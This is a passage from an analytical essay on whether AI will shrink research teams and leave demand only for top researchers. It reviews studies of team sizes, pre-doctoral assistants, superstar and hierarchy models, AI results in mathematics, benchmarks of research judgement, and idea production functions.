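Fourie also looked for early signs of change among 2,279 PIs, who posted 36,186 preprints (papers that researchers release before peer review). On the rising side of the peak, PIs whose work involves little physical activity should have gained co-authors faster than others in their field as AI improved. They had not done so by December 2025, and provisional data to June 2026 show no effect either. The number of papers per PI showed no clearer response. The margins of error are wide, so the study could have missed a substantial effect.

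Fourie argues that this is because hardly any researchers were using AI for whole tasks yet. The evidence comes from Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (Lyttelton, Massenkoff and Wilmers, 2026), which reports a survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists from February and March 2026. Although 81 per cent had used AI in their research, only 20 per cent regularly used a coding agent, a system that can write and run a whole data analysis by itself. The share was 39 per cent among economists, 25 per cent among political scientists and 6 per cent in public health. These figures probably overstate adoption at the time, because Anthropic recruited people by offering access to the coding agent it sells, which is the most popular one. They are also out of date, since the survey is now nine months old.

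In the survey, just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs used coding agents every week, more than twice the rate among tenured professors. The people who do the hands-on work were automating it themselves, which doesn't match the image of a professor who replaces students with agents. Agents make each junior researcher more productive, so a PI may need fewer of them. But because juniors were the main users, many PIs could not yet have done the work without them.

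Researchers who used coding agents had started about 10 per cent more empirical projects in the previous six months than others of the same discipline and career stage, and had posted about 75 per cent more working papers, but they had not submitted more papers to journals. The extra papers may not have been ready to submit, or agents may help more with starting a project than with finishing one, as Demirer and colleagues found for software. The early adopters may also have been more productive before they used agents.

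### Larger teams in funding proposals

The best evidence that AI makes teams larger comes from funding proposals. Hosseinioun, Uzzi and Fosse (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Science*, studied proposals to a large international funding agency, including rejected ones. They identified which projects planned to use AI and what for, and compared budgets, teams and later publications. Projects with AI had larger teams, devoted more of their resources to people and covered a broader set of tasks. Their scientific results were only modestly better, and the improvement was concentrated among the most successful projects.

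A PI can ask for a bigger budget in a proposal, so these projects resemble Fourie's laboratory more than the laboratory with a fixed grant. But ambitious applicants may be more likely both to ask for a large team and to include AI. And if the agency's budget is fixed, larger teams in some projects leave less money for others.

The growth may not last. Hosseinioun and colleagues found that ideation and experimentation expanded in projects with AI, and that language models are increasingly able to help with both. If AI takes over these activities, projects could stop needing the extra staff they now justify.

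### Fewer people per task in published papers

Published papers suggest a small change in the opposite direction. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) examined 117,211 multi-author papers from PLOS ONE, a journal that covers most of science. Since 2018, the journal's papers have stated which authors contributed to each of 14 roles, such as software, supervision and writing the first draft. Bianchini and Coroama grouped these roles into six activities and tracked the share of each team that took part in each activity before and after ChatGPT's release.

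| Activity | Change in share of authors taking part, 2022 to 2025 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Writing | −2.7 |
| Ideation | −2.6 |
| Coordination | −1.4 |
| Execution | −0.9 |
| Data and coding | About 0, after rising before 2022 |

The sixth activity, funding and resources, showed no reliable change. For a team of ten, the fall in ideation means that about one fewer person contributes ideas for every four papers. Authors also became more specialised. By 2025 each contributed to 0.08 fewer activities than in 2022, against an average of about 3.2, and their work overlapped less with that of their colleagues.

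Bianchini and Coroama think language models give each researcher some of the skills that used to require a colleague. As a result, more people can do a given task and fewer need to work on it together. The changes occurred almost entirely in new teams, meaning groups of authors who had not published before in that exact combination. Teams with a shared history hardly changed, perhaps because they had already settled who does what. This contrast is some evidence that the changes do not simply reflect a general shift in how authors report their contributions, which should have affected both kinds of team.

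Other details fit the explanation less well. Coding is among the things AI does best, yet participation in coding held up, while participation in ideation fell almost as much as in writing. Bianchini and Coroama cite OpenAI data in which ideation accounts for only about 7 per cent of scientists' requests to ChatGPT, compared with more than 30 per cent for writing and communication. AI may also enable people to code who couldn't before, which would offset the fall. Alternatively, something else may have changed after 2022. Every team got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so there is no unaffected group for comparison.

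The clearest changes were in medicine and economics. In mathematics, where Fourie expects the first peak, the only clear change was that authors' roles overlapped less. This is weak evidence against Fourie because the sample contained only about 1,400 mathematics papers, from a journal that most pure mathematicians don't use.

The average team shrank from 6.62 authors in 2018–19 to 6.23 in 2024–25, a fall of about 6 per cent. Newly formed teams became smaller, while those with a shared history grew from 4.19 to 4.85. These are raw averages, so they may reflect changes in who publishes in the journal.

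Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Smaller, Younger, and More Visible?*, used word patterns to estimate how much of the text a language model had altered in each of 144,930 papers from the PLoS and Nature journals. They then matched papers that scored high on this measure with similar low-scoring papers from the same journal and discipline. The high-scoring papers averaged 6.13 authors and the low-scoring ones 6.39, a difference of 4 per cent. In the Nature journals alone, the difference was about the same size but could have been due to chance.

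The word patterns are an uncertain sign of AI use. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold for a high score so that 5 per cent of papers from before ChatGPT exceeded it. After ChatGPT's release, 24 per cent of PLoS papers and 11 per cent of Nature papers did. If 5 per cent of all papers still exceed the threshold without unusual use of AI, nearly half of the high-scoring Nature papers may be false alarms, which would make a real difference in team size harder to detect. Team size could also affect AI use, rather than the reverse, because a small team without a fluent English writer has more reason to use AI.

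Zhang and colleagues found that researchers on high-scoring papers had been publishing for an average of 17.6 years, compared with 18.5 years for those on other papers. If AI were mainly replacing junior researchers, the high-scoring papers should have the more experienced authors. The difference may arise because younger researchers use AI more, as they do in the social sciences. But there is no sign in these papers that senior researchers have begun to publish without junior colleagues.

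### Why the findings differ

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as AI. A project that proposes to use AI may need specialists to build or adapt a model for its own data, but anyone can use a chatbot to edit a paragraph or fix some code without a specialist's help. It is quite plausible that building AI increases hiring while using finished AI products reduces it.

The papers that Zhang and colleagues studied also predate the surge in coding agents in late 2025, since the PLoS papers end in May 2025 and the Nature papers in September 2024. A paper from 2024 usually reports work by a team that formed a year or more earlier, when chatbots were much weaker. Differences of 4 to 6 per cent are far smaller than the changes in Fourie's model, and they provide very little evidence about a laboratory where agents do most of the execution.

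The studies also measure different things. A budget shows whom a PI plans to pay, whereas an author list can include unpaid collaborators and leave out technicians. A team can also grow while fewer people take part in each task. Suppose six people share four tasks, with three people on each, so that everyone works on two tasks. If the project expands to eight tasks with two people on each, it will need eight people for everyone to still work on two. The findings of both Hosseinioun and colleagues and Bianchini and Coroama are consistent with broader projects that have fewer people on each task.

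Both studies of published papers left out papers with a single author, so they could not detect the most extreme change, teams shrinking to one person. Lemire predicts more single-author papers, and Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Matsui that found a rebound in them in several disciplines.

Smaller teams don't necessarily mean fewer researchers, since a hundred people can form 20 teams of five or 25 teams of four. Fourie's model holds the number of leaders fixed, but AI may increase it. As Fourie notes, *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists’ Impact but Contract Science’s Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found that scientists who adopt AI publish more and become project leaders earlier. If more people lead small teams, the number of authors per paper could fall while the profession stays the same size.

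### Research assistants before the PhD

In economics and related fields, many people now work as research assistants for a couple of years before starting a PhD. These pre-doctoral jobs consist largely of coding and data analysis, so one might expect AI to eliminate them early. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (Wang, 2025) models how AI affects them.

Pre-doctoral research assistants accept less pay than they could get in finance or technology because they hope for a strong recommendation letter. Admissions committees value the letter because they are bad at predicting who will become a good researcher. Six years after graduating, the median Harvard economics PhD had published the equivalent of 0.04 papers in the *American Economic Review*, a leading journal, according to a study by Conley and Önder that Wang cites. A pre-doctoral job serves as a long trial of a potential researcher. A university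 might want to keep that trial even if AI could do all the assistant's work, but the principal investigator who pays for the assistant is hiring for the work.

In Wang's model, AI can replace assistants or make them more productive. Principal investigators hire fewer assistants when replacement dominates, and small elite teams become more valuable when AI mainly makes good assistants better. The outcome also depends on the investigators' goals. Those who want as many publications as possible automate the routine work and hire assistants to manage many projects, while those who care more about quality use AI to support assistants who contribute ideas.

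Wang represents the desire for quantity by giving every extra publication the same value, as Fourie's laboratory does. For PIs who care about quality, the value of N publications is proportional to log(1 + N), so the first few matter most. This resembles tenure decisions in economics, where a few papers in the top five journals can be enough to earn tenure. If Fourie's leader valued output on a purely logarithmic scale, the laboratory would choose to spend the same amount on execution however cheap AI became, and its headcount would fall exactly as it does with a fixed grant. A team can therefore shrink even when its funder would pay for more, if its leader places little value on more papers.

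Research assistants don't necessarily benefit when AI makes them more productive. Suppose 200 applicants with strong letters compete for 100 PhD places, so each has a one in two chance. If AI helps 400 people produce work that earns a strong letter, each applicant's chance drops to one in four, although everyone has achieved more. Wang calls this an arms race, and it happens even if no PI hires fewer assistants.

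AI also makes the letters less informative, because an assistant can hand in polished code without understanding it. Wang calls this "effort laundering" and expects PIs who care about their reputation to respond by judging assistants on original contributions and on work the PIs can watch them do. Such close supervision takes time, which is the scarcest resource for the leader Fourie describes.

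## Whether only the best researchers stay in demand

The leader of a research team can direct only so many people. If AI agents do research assistants' work and need less supervision, the best leaders could each run many more projects, and funders might stop paying for projects run by anyone else. For that to happen, the best researchers would have to be much better than the rest and remain better than AI.

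### Superstars and hierarchies

In 1981 the economist Sherwin Rosen explained why a few people earn most of the money in markets such as music. Buyers see lesser talent as a poor substitute for greater talent, since ten mediocre concerts don't add up to one great one. A recording also costs little more to sell to a million people than to a thousand. When both conditions hold, a small difference in talent leads to a huge difference in income, because nearly everyone buys the slightly better recording.

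Several weak papers rarely add up to an important one, so research meets Rosen's condition about talent fairly well. The best researchers have found it harder to serve the whole market, because every new result takes some of their time. AI could change that. Suppose 100 leaders each run one project at a time, and AI lets each of them run 20. The best five could then run every project if funders want only 100, but all 100 leaders would stay busy if funders want 2,000. Rosen's theory explains why funders would hire the best leaders first, but how many others they hire depends on how many projects they want.

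In 2000 Luis Garicano, the economist behind the model of autonomous AI described earlier, explained why experts work with less knowledgeable people. Workers take problems as they arrive, solve the common ones and pass the rest to someone who knows more, which saves the experts' scarce time. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) quotes Alfred Sloan, a former head of General Motors, who wrote in 1924: "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

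An AI that solved only the common problems could even increase demand for experts. Suppose workers used to take on 100 problems and pass 20 of them to experts. If AI takes on 1,000 problems and passes on only 5 per cent, the experts get 50 instead of 20.

### Routine workers and geniuses

Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2025), in *Genius on Demand*, model what happens when AI can do the work of the best people in almost unlimited quantities. In their model, questions lie along a line from 0 to 1, and people already know the answer to the question in the middle. Every other question is at some distance d from that one, up to 0.5. Neighbouring questions tend to have similar answers, so the known answer becomes a less reliable guide as d increases.

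A routine worker extrapolates from what people already know, like a junior doctor making a standard diagnosis or a paralegal applying a precedent. The uncertainty of the answer grows in proportion to d. Let q be the uncertainty at which an answer is no longer worth acting on, and let a perfect answer be worth 1. A routine worker's answer is then worth

V_R = 1 − d/q

up to a distance of q, and nothing beyond it.

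A genius works out the exact answer from first principles, like a scientist who invents an algorithm for an unsolved problem. This takes more effort the further the question is from existing knowledge, so the net value of the answer is

V_G = 1 − ηd²,

where a lower η means a more efficient genius. The model assumes that η is at most 4, which makes even the most distant question worth a genius's effort.

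A manager decides who answers which question. Routine workers are plentiful and geniuses are scarce, so the manager uses geniuses where they add the most. Suppose that q is 0.4 and η is 2. Compared with a routine worker, a genius adds 0.42 at a distance of 0.2 and 0.68 at a distance of 0.4, but only 0.5 at the maximum distance of 0.5. Before AI, the best use of a genius is therefore on questions at the edge of what routine workers can do, and not on the hardest questions of all. (If η is above 1/(2q²), or 3.125 here, the best place is slightly inside that edge.)

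AI works like a genius in this model, and its answers are worth

V_AI = 1 − η_AI·d².

The supply of AI is unlimited, but AI is never more efficient than the best humans, because η_AI is never lower than η. In the short run, contracts and habits keep routine workers on their old questions. AI takes over the nearer questions that geniuses used to answer and also answers questions that nobody had answered before, while the human geniuses move to the furthest questions.

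In the long run, the manager compares AI with routine workers too. AI does at least as well on a question at distance d if

1 − η_AI·d² ≥ 1 − d/q, which means η_AI ≤ 1/(qd).

This condition is hardest to meet at the largest distance that a routine worker can handle, where d equals q. AI therefore displaces every routine worker if

η_AI ≤ 1/q².

With q at 0.4, the threshold is 6.25. AI can reach it while still being much worse than a genius. If η is 2, an AI that is three times as inefficient as a human genius still leaves routine workers with nothing to do. The table shows what an answer is worth at different distances.

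| Distance from the known answer | Routine worker (q = 0.4) | AI, η_AI = 8 | AI, η_AI = 3 | Human genius, η = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.88 | 0.92 |
| 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.73 | 0.82 |
| 0.35 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.28 | 0.52 | 0.68 |
| 0.5 | No answer | −1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

When η_AI is 8, AI and routine workers do equally well at a distance of 1/(8 × 0.4), or about 0.31. Routine workers keep only the questions between 0.31 and 0.4, where their answers are worth least. They could handle 80 per cent of all questions before AI and now have at most 17.5 per cent. AI takes the easy questions because it gets them exactly right with almost no effort.

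#### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out what people and AI cost. The manager considers only the value of the answers, so the model can't predict pay, and small costs would change who does what. With η_AI at 8, a routine worker's answer is worth at most 0.12 more than the best alternative. If people cost over 0.12 more than AI, the manager would stop using routine workers. If AI cost more, routine workers would keep some of the very easiest questions, where their answers are almost as good as AI's.

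Knowledge doesn't accumulate in the model either. A genius's answer is used once and then lost, whereas in real research other people can build on a published result. If the model included this, each discovery would create more work that routine workers could do, although AI could do that work too.

Even if the best humans stay ahead of AI, they may matter much less. Suppose there are enough human geniuses to answer a tenth of all questions. Without AI, employing them raises the total value of all answers from 0.40 to 0.47, or by 17 per cent. If AI with an η_AI of 3 answers everything else, employing them raises the total from 0.75 to 0.77, or by 3 per cent. They still do some work better than anyone else or any AI, but an employer loses little by doing without them. By contrast, people who claim that a few top experts will be enough usually suggest that those experts will become more valuable.

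### How much AI knows and whether it can work alone

Ide and Talamàs put AI into one of Garicano's hierarchies. Their model includes pay, which *Genius on Demand* does not. Everyone in the model has work, so it predicts people's roles and incomes but not the number of jobs.

If AI can work alone but knows only as much as a routine worker, the most knowledgeable people gain because they can supervise AI instead of more expensive people. The least knowledgeable lose because they have to compete with AI and the best experts are no longer available to help them. People in the middle move from routine work to solving problems.

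If an AI can work alone and knows as much as an expert, the least knowledgeable people also gain, because they can take hard problems to a cheap AI. The most knowledgeable still gain from using AI for routine work. The weaker experts lose out and move down to routine work, because AI now gives the advice they used to give.

AI that can only advise people, whether for technical or legal reasons, mainly helps the least knowledgeable. It solves their hard problems without competing for their routine work, but it competes with experts to give advice. Total output is also lower than with AI that can work alone. A rule requiring a human researcher to carry out every project would therefore protect ordinary researchers, but less research would get done.

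#### Tasks that AI opens or closes

In *AI in Science*, Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) ask who can still take part in each stage of research. AI opens a task when it lets people without narrow technical training do it. Tools that simplify data analysis, for example, might allow many more social scientists to do empirical work. AI closes a task when only people with a rare skill can use the tool well. In theoretical physics, AI might help only those who can already formulate a good hypothesis, and drive others out of that work.

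*AI in Science* measures bottlenecks with a geometric mean, which is low whenever any one task is short of staff. Suppose a field has 100 researchers and four tasks, with 40 people on each of two tasks, 15 on another and 5 on the last. The geometric mean is 18.6. If AI makes the last task easy enough for five people to move there from one of the crowded tasks, the mean rises 15 per cent, to 21.4. These five people don't have to be outstanding, only good enough to do the task that was holding everyone else up.

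AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, seems to have created more work for researchers than it removed. *AI in Science* cites a 2024 study by Cavalli in which specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that researchers still determine protein structures by experiment at nearly the same rate as before. Basic research on proteins that had no known structure before AlphaFold grew by 15 to 40 per cent relative to research on other proteins. AI became extremely good at a central task in this field without reducing it to a few experts, but experiments on proteins still need people in a laboratory.

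Opening a task to more people can lower the pay of those who already do it, as with the inventory clerks. Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) argue in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* that only technology that creates new tasks is unambiguously good for workers.

*AI in Science* assumes that human judgement will remain necessary for roughly the next ten years. Recent evidence can test both this assumption and the one in *Genius on Demand* that AI never overtakes the best humans.

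### AI's results in mathematics

In *Genius on Demand*, humans have their greatest advantage on the questions furthest from existing knowledge. Mathematics has many such questions, and AI answered three of the most famous in the autumn of 2026.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the pattern of the prime numbers. Alpöge found the proof by working with Claude. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran several checking programs on it and confirmed the next day that every step was valid.

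The Navier–Stokes problem is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. In September, OpenAI published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, as Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a professor at New York University, announced a stronger result, which they had also reached with a great deal of help from AI.

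GeekRadar reported in *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026) that an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in papers dated 4 December. The conjecture was that any space matching the four-dimensional sphere continuously must also match it smoothly.

Outstanding mathematicians had worked on these problems for decades without solving them. So for at least some very distant questions, AI is already more efficient than the best humans working alone, and the assumption that η_AI can't fall below η is false. We can't infer from these successes how often AI fails on comparable problems, but the assumption holds only if humans are ahead on all of them.

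The results are still compatible with a lasting advantage for the best humans working with AI. Alpöge and Buckmaster are expert mathematicians, and they got further on Navier–Stokes than OpenAI had in September. Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing about the pair's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, an expert's choice of method mattered even to the solution that 10,000 agents found. Perhaps mathematics is now at a stage where a few experts with AI can replace many other people.

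Humans also posed all three questions. Riemann stated his hypothesis 167 years ago, and generations of mathematicians had agreed that it was important, so solving it required no judgement about what was worth solving. The proof also gave people little understanding. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to write it in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Some mathematicians see explaining such proofs as part of their future role, but explaining needs different skills from proving, and the best people at one may not be the best at the other.

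### Choosing experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested AI systems on one part of research judgement, designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. It used eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing the data to train a model on. The system under test described each experiment in words, and a separate AI agent wrote the code and reported the results. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one powerful chip.

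For comparison, Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them worked on each problem with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt at each was used as the standard.

Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If an expert needed 40 hours of computing to reach a certain score, the model needed about 17. An attempt by the model cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including pay. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results, regardless of the computing used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

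These problems are tidier than most research, because each came with a clear score that let the AI check how well it was doing. On four of the problems, Jaffe and Sherburn also tested the models without access to the score, and efficiency roughly halved. The efficiency of Claude Opus 5.0, an older model, fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54. But with only four problems, the fall could be due to chance, and no experts tried the problems without the score.

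The best experts were better at telling a real improvement from luck. They first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, the model whose records Jaffe and Sherburn describe in most detail, rarely repeated an experiment.

Jaffe and Sherburn found no evidence that humans are still the only source of really new ideas. They had an AI classify 540 of the models' solutions by originality, and none contained a component that was absent from the existing literature, but neither did any of the experts' solutions. The experts mostly combined known methods, as the better models did. Original ideas may be too rare to show up in a test of this length, whether humans or models take it.

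### Choosing questions

*TasteVal* gives everyone the same problems, so it can't show who is better at choosing them. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) tested that skill in political science. They asked 19 models to propose studies of American politics, each with an important question and a convincing way to answer it. PhD candidates and AI graders then compared the proposals with condensed versions of well-known papers by Jim Snyder, a leading researcher in the field, without knowing which was which.

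Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 beat Snyder's papers on study design. GPT-4, from 2023, did so only 9 per cent of the time. But the graders mostly thought that Snyder asked better questions. The models had a slight advantage on design, because many of the papers are decades old and the models could draw on what political scientists have learned about method since then. The choice of papers may have favoured Snyder on questions, because Hall and Myers chose highly cited ones, which are not typical of even a great researcher's ideas.

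Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested whether models can tell good research proposals from bad ones, using 92 pairs of AI safety proposals written by an AI and scored by experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the researchers in 60 per cent of pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so in 77 per cent, and guessing would give 50 per cent. Each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points. There is no sign of rapid progress since then. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026), by Sarah Wang, describes a November rerun in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

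Humans therefore seem to be better than AI at choosing questions, but the same studies raise doubts about how much good judgement people have. In Hall and Myers's data, human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. The researchers in *TASTE* agreed only 53 per cent of the time before they discussed the proposals. The figure of 77 per cent comes from pairs where the researchers had talked, felt confident and gave scores at least two points apart on a five-point scale.

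If experts hardly agree on which questions are good, funders will struggle to identify the few people who choose them best. Some researchers may still choose far better questions than others, but the value of a question often becomes clear only years later. A funder who can't recognise the best researchers in advance has a reason to support many researchers with different opinions rather than only a few.

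AI may also be able to learn whatever experts do agree on. Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, found that leading models ranked 31 per cent of research pitches correctly, which is close to chance. Models they trained on journals' past decisions did better than both the leading models and human experts. Journals' decisions reflect fashion as well as quality, so this is only partly a test of judgement. Still, the result suggests that general-purpose models do badly partly because they lack suitable training, which developers can fix.

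### If the best have no lasting advantage

AI could soon overtake the best researchers once it is better than ordinary ones. Suppose the best researchers are four times as efficient as average ones at choosing experiments. If AI's efficiency doubled every three months, as it has recently, it would go from the average to the top in six months. If it doubled every 14 months, as it did before December 2025, this would take a little over two years. Both periods are shorter than a PhD, so students who start training to join the best researchers could finish after AI has caught up with them.

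In *Genius on Demand*, a human genius's answer to a question at distance d is worth (η_AI − η)d² more than AI's, where a lower η means greater efficiency. If AI becomes as efficient as the genius, their answers are worth the same at every distance. If AI becomes more efficient, the genius falls furthest behind on the most distant questions, which are the hardest. With η at 2 and η_AI at 1, AI's answer is worth 0.25 more than the genius's at a distance of 0.5, but only 0.01 more at a distance of 0.1. If computing power were scarce, the manager would therefore use AI on the hardest questions and leave the easy ones to people. The manager would have little reason to prefer geniuses for the very easiest questions, because routine workers answer those almost as well.

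Pay among researchers should then become more equal, though not necessarily high. Ide and Talamàs mention a textbook model by Pancs in which machines as able as the most capable humans eliminate all inequality in income from work. People might still have jobs that require a human signature or physical work. Hall and Myers suggest that people might even value a research question because a human chose it. None of these jobs requires a person to be among the best in the world.

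Access to AI could create a different kind of elite. In September OpenAI used about 880,000 agent-hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, an amount few universities could afford. If results depend mainly on computing power, Rosen's superstars will be the researchers with the largest budgets. They may be excellent scientists, since funders tend to give more money to people with good records. But others could match their work by spending more, so the reason to train only the most talented students would disappear.

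### Whether AI has widened the gaps so far

AI can widen the gap between two researchers and later narrow it. *Automation Experiments and Inequality* shows that the effect depends on which tasks each person is good at and how good AI is at those tasks. Suppose one researcher scores 9 for ideas and 5 for coding, for a total of 14, and a colleague scores 3 for ideas and 7 for coding, for a total of 10. If AI can code at a level of 10, both use it and their totals become 19 and 13, so the gap grows from 4 to 6. If AI then learns to produce ideas at a level of 8, the weaker researcher uses it for those too, which raises their total to 18 and reduces the gap to 1.

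This may explain why studies of AI at work disagree. Ide and Talamàs cite several in which AI helped the least skilled workers most, and others in which it helped skilled workers and replaced less skilled ones. They suggest that AI only gave advice in the first group of studies, but could do basic work on its own in the second.

One study cited as evidence that AI widens the gap between the best researchers and the rest is no longer usable. In 2024 Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at MIT, reported that an AI tool had nearly doubled the output of the best scientists at a large materials laboratory while hardly helping the weakest third. The result attracted a lot of attention because it was about real researchers and fitted the idea that a top tier has superior judgement. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had no confidence in the data or the findings. Arguments that rely on this study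 alone should be disregarded.

The largest remaining study, Hao and colleagues' work on AI and scientific careers (*Nature*, 2026), used a language model to find 310,957 papers that applied AI among 41.3 million natural science papers from 1980 to 2025. Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not and received 4.84 times as many citations. In physics, scientists who used AI averaged 183 citations a year and those who did not averaged 51, according to Physics World's *Using AI boosts scientific productivity and career prospects, finds study* (2026).

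Citations were also more unequal among papers that used AI. Their Gini coefficient was 0.754, compared with 0.690 for other papers. The coefficient is 0 when every paper has the same number of citations and approaches 1 when a single paper has them all. Teams that used AI had 31 per cent fewer junior scientists and 11 per cent fewer established ones. This looks like what we would expect if the few-experts claim were true, with more recognition for the leading work and fewer places for beginners.

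But scientists choose whether to use AI, and those who do may have been more productive anyway. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for those who used AI, but they acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect. Early records don't include everything that matters later, such as ambition or a well-funded laboratory.

A good part of the difference in output could also come from how Hao and colleagues define AI users. They count scientists as AI users if they have published a paper that used AI, and a scientist with more papers has more chances to have done so. Only 0.75 per cent of the papers used AI. If these were scattered among scientists at random, someone with 10 papers would have a 7 per cent chance of counting as an AI user, and someone with 30 papers a 20 per cent chance. AI users would therefore have more papers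 on average even if AI had no effect on output.

Most of the papers in this study also used older, specialised AI methods that took considerable skill to apply, and large language models appear only in its last few years. Any advantage that skill gave scientists may shrink when anyone can describe an analysis in a sentence and have an agent carry it out. The Gini coefficient compares papers, so it doesn't measure inequality between people.

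Using citations to decide which researchers to keep would be risky even if AI does cause the advantage. Hao and colleagues found that papers using AI covered an almost 5 per cent narrower range of topics than other papers, because AI drew scientists towards subjects with plenty of data. James Evans, who co-wrote the study, says in Brown (2026), *Using AI gives researchers a career boost*, that it would be "tragic" to exclude scientists who don't use AI, because they work on a wider set of problems. A funder who supported only the most cited researchers would tend to drop those scientists first.

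## How much more research society would want if it cost less

The number of researchers a country needs depends on how much new knowledge governments and companies will pay for, how much each researcher can produce, and whether something else, such as equipment or patients for a trial, runs out first. Nothing fixes this number the way the number of children fixes how many primary school teachers a country needs. The claim that a few top experts will be enough assumes that demand for research won't grow much when AI makes it cheaper.

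### Why steady progress takes more and more research

Economists describe research with an idea production function, a formula that relates progress to the effort behind it. Let A be the level of technology, meaning how much an economy can produce with given amounts of labour and equipment, and let R be research effort. A common version is

g = α · R / A^β,

where g is the growth rate of A, and α and β are constants. If β is above zero, every advance makes the next one harder.

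In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones, Van Reenen and Webb measured research productivity by dividing the growth rate of various technologies by the research effort spent on them. It was falling in almost every case they studied. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. In the American economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

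Their estimate of β for the whole economy is about 3, so each 1 per cent rise in the level of technology makes further progress about 3 per cent harder. For technology to keep growing by 2 per cent a year, research effort has to rise by about 6 per cent a year, doubling every 12 years. If effort stayed constant, growth would fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent after about 17 years, and to 0.5 per cent after 50.

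Spending has risen at roughly this pace. According to *How AI could slow scientific progress*, the seven largest funders quadrupled their investment in research and development (R&D) between 2000 and 2021, or nearly 7 per cent a year. The essay argues that science slowed anyway because of how it is organised, and compares producing more papers to adding lanes to a motorway when a toll booth is causing the queue. The Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that the obstacle to growth is putting ideas into practice. If either is right, extra researchers and extra AI are both worth less than the formula implies.

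The formula also shows why a number of researchers can be "enough" only for a particular rate of progress. Suppose AI makes every researcher ten times as productive and then stops improving. Society could keep technology growing at 2 per cent with a tenth of its researchers, but it would then have to add 6 per cent a year, and after 38 years it would be back at the original number. Or it could keep everyone. Growth would jump to 20 per cent and decline to 2 per cent over 15 years, by which time technology would have advanced as far as it otherwise would in 38. (This is too optimistic, because ten times the effort in one year produces a lot of duplicated work, and some experiments can't be hurried.)

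### Substitutes and bottlenecks in research

So far R has been a single quantity, but humans and machines now both contribute to it. Let H be human research and M machine research, and set both to 1 at the start. If a machine can do anything a researcher can, the two are perfect substitutes and

R = ½H + ½M.

If research needs both, a simple formula is

R = 1 / (½/H + ½/M).

The table shows how much research the original number of humans could produce under each assumption, and how many humans it would take to produce only the original amount.

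| Machine research (M) | R if substitutes | Humans needed for R = 1 | R if both necessary | Humans needed for R = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 5.5 | 0 | 1.82 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 0 | 1.98 | 0.50 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 0 | 2 | 0.50 |

If human and machine research are both necessary, unlimited machine research only doubles total output. Half as many researchers could then produce the old output, so researchers' jobs would be safe only if society wanted at least twice as much research. People who think AI can't replace researchers sometimes overlook this when they find the limit reassuring.

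Society would probably need more human researchers eventually if it wanted steady growth. If research effort (R) has to rise by 6 per cent a year and machines can only double it, that doubling covers about 12 years of growth. After that, the number of human researchers has to grow by 6 per cent a year again. If machines are perfect substitutes for human researchers, that number never has to grow, as long as machine research grows fast enough.

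The weight of one half is arbitrary. If the human part has a weight of w, unlimited machine research multiplies the total by at most 1/w. Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026), whose lead authors include Benjamin Jones, the economist who proposed the burden of knowledge, estimates how much AI could increase output in real fields. According to a Korean summary of the paper, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), AI's current abilities could roughly double research output in statistics and computer science, and automating every step that isn't physical could multiply it by up to 15 or 16. In the simple formula, a multiple of 16 corresponds to a w of about 6 per cent. These figures are scenarios, not forecasts, and Anthropic sells the AI it studied. Laboratory work limits the gains in biology and chemistry, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic* (2026).

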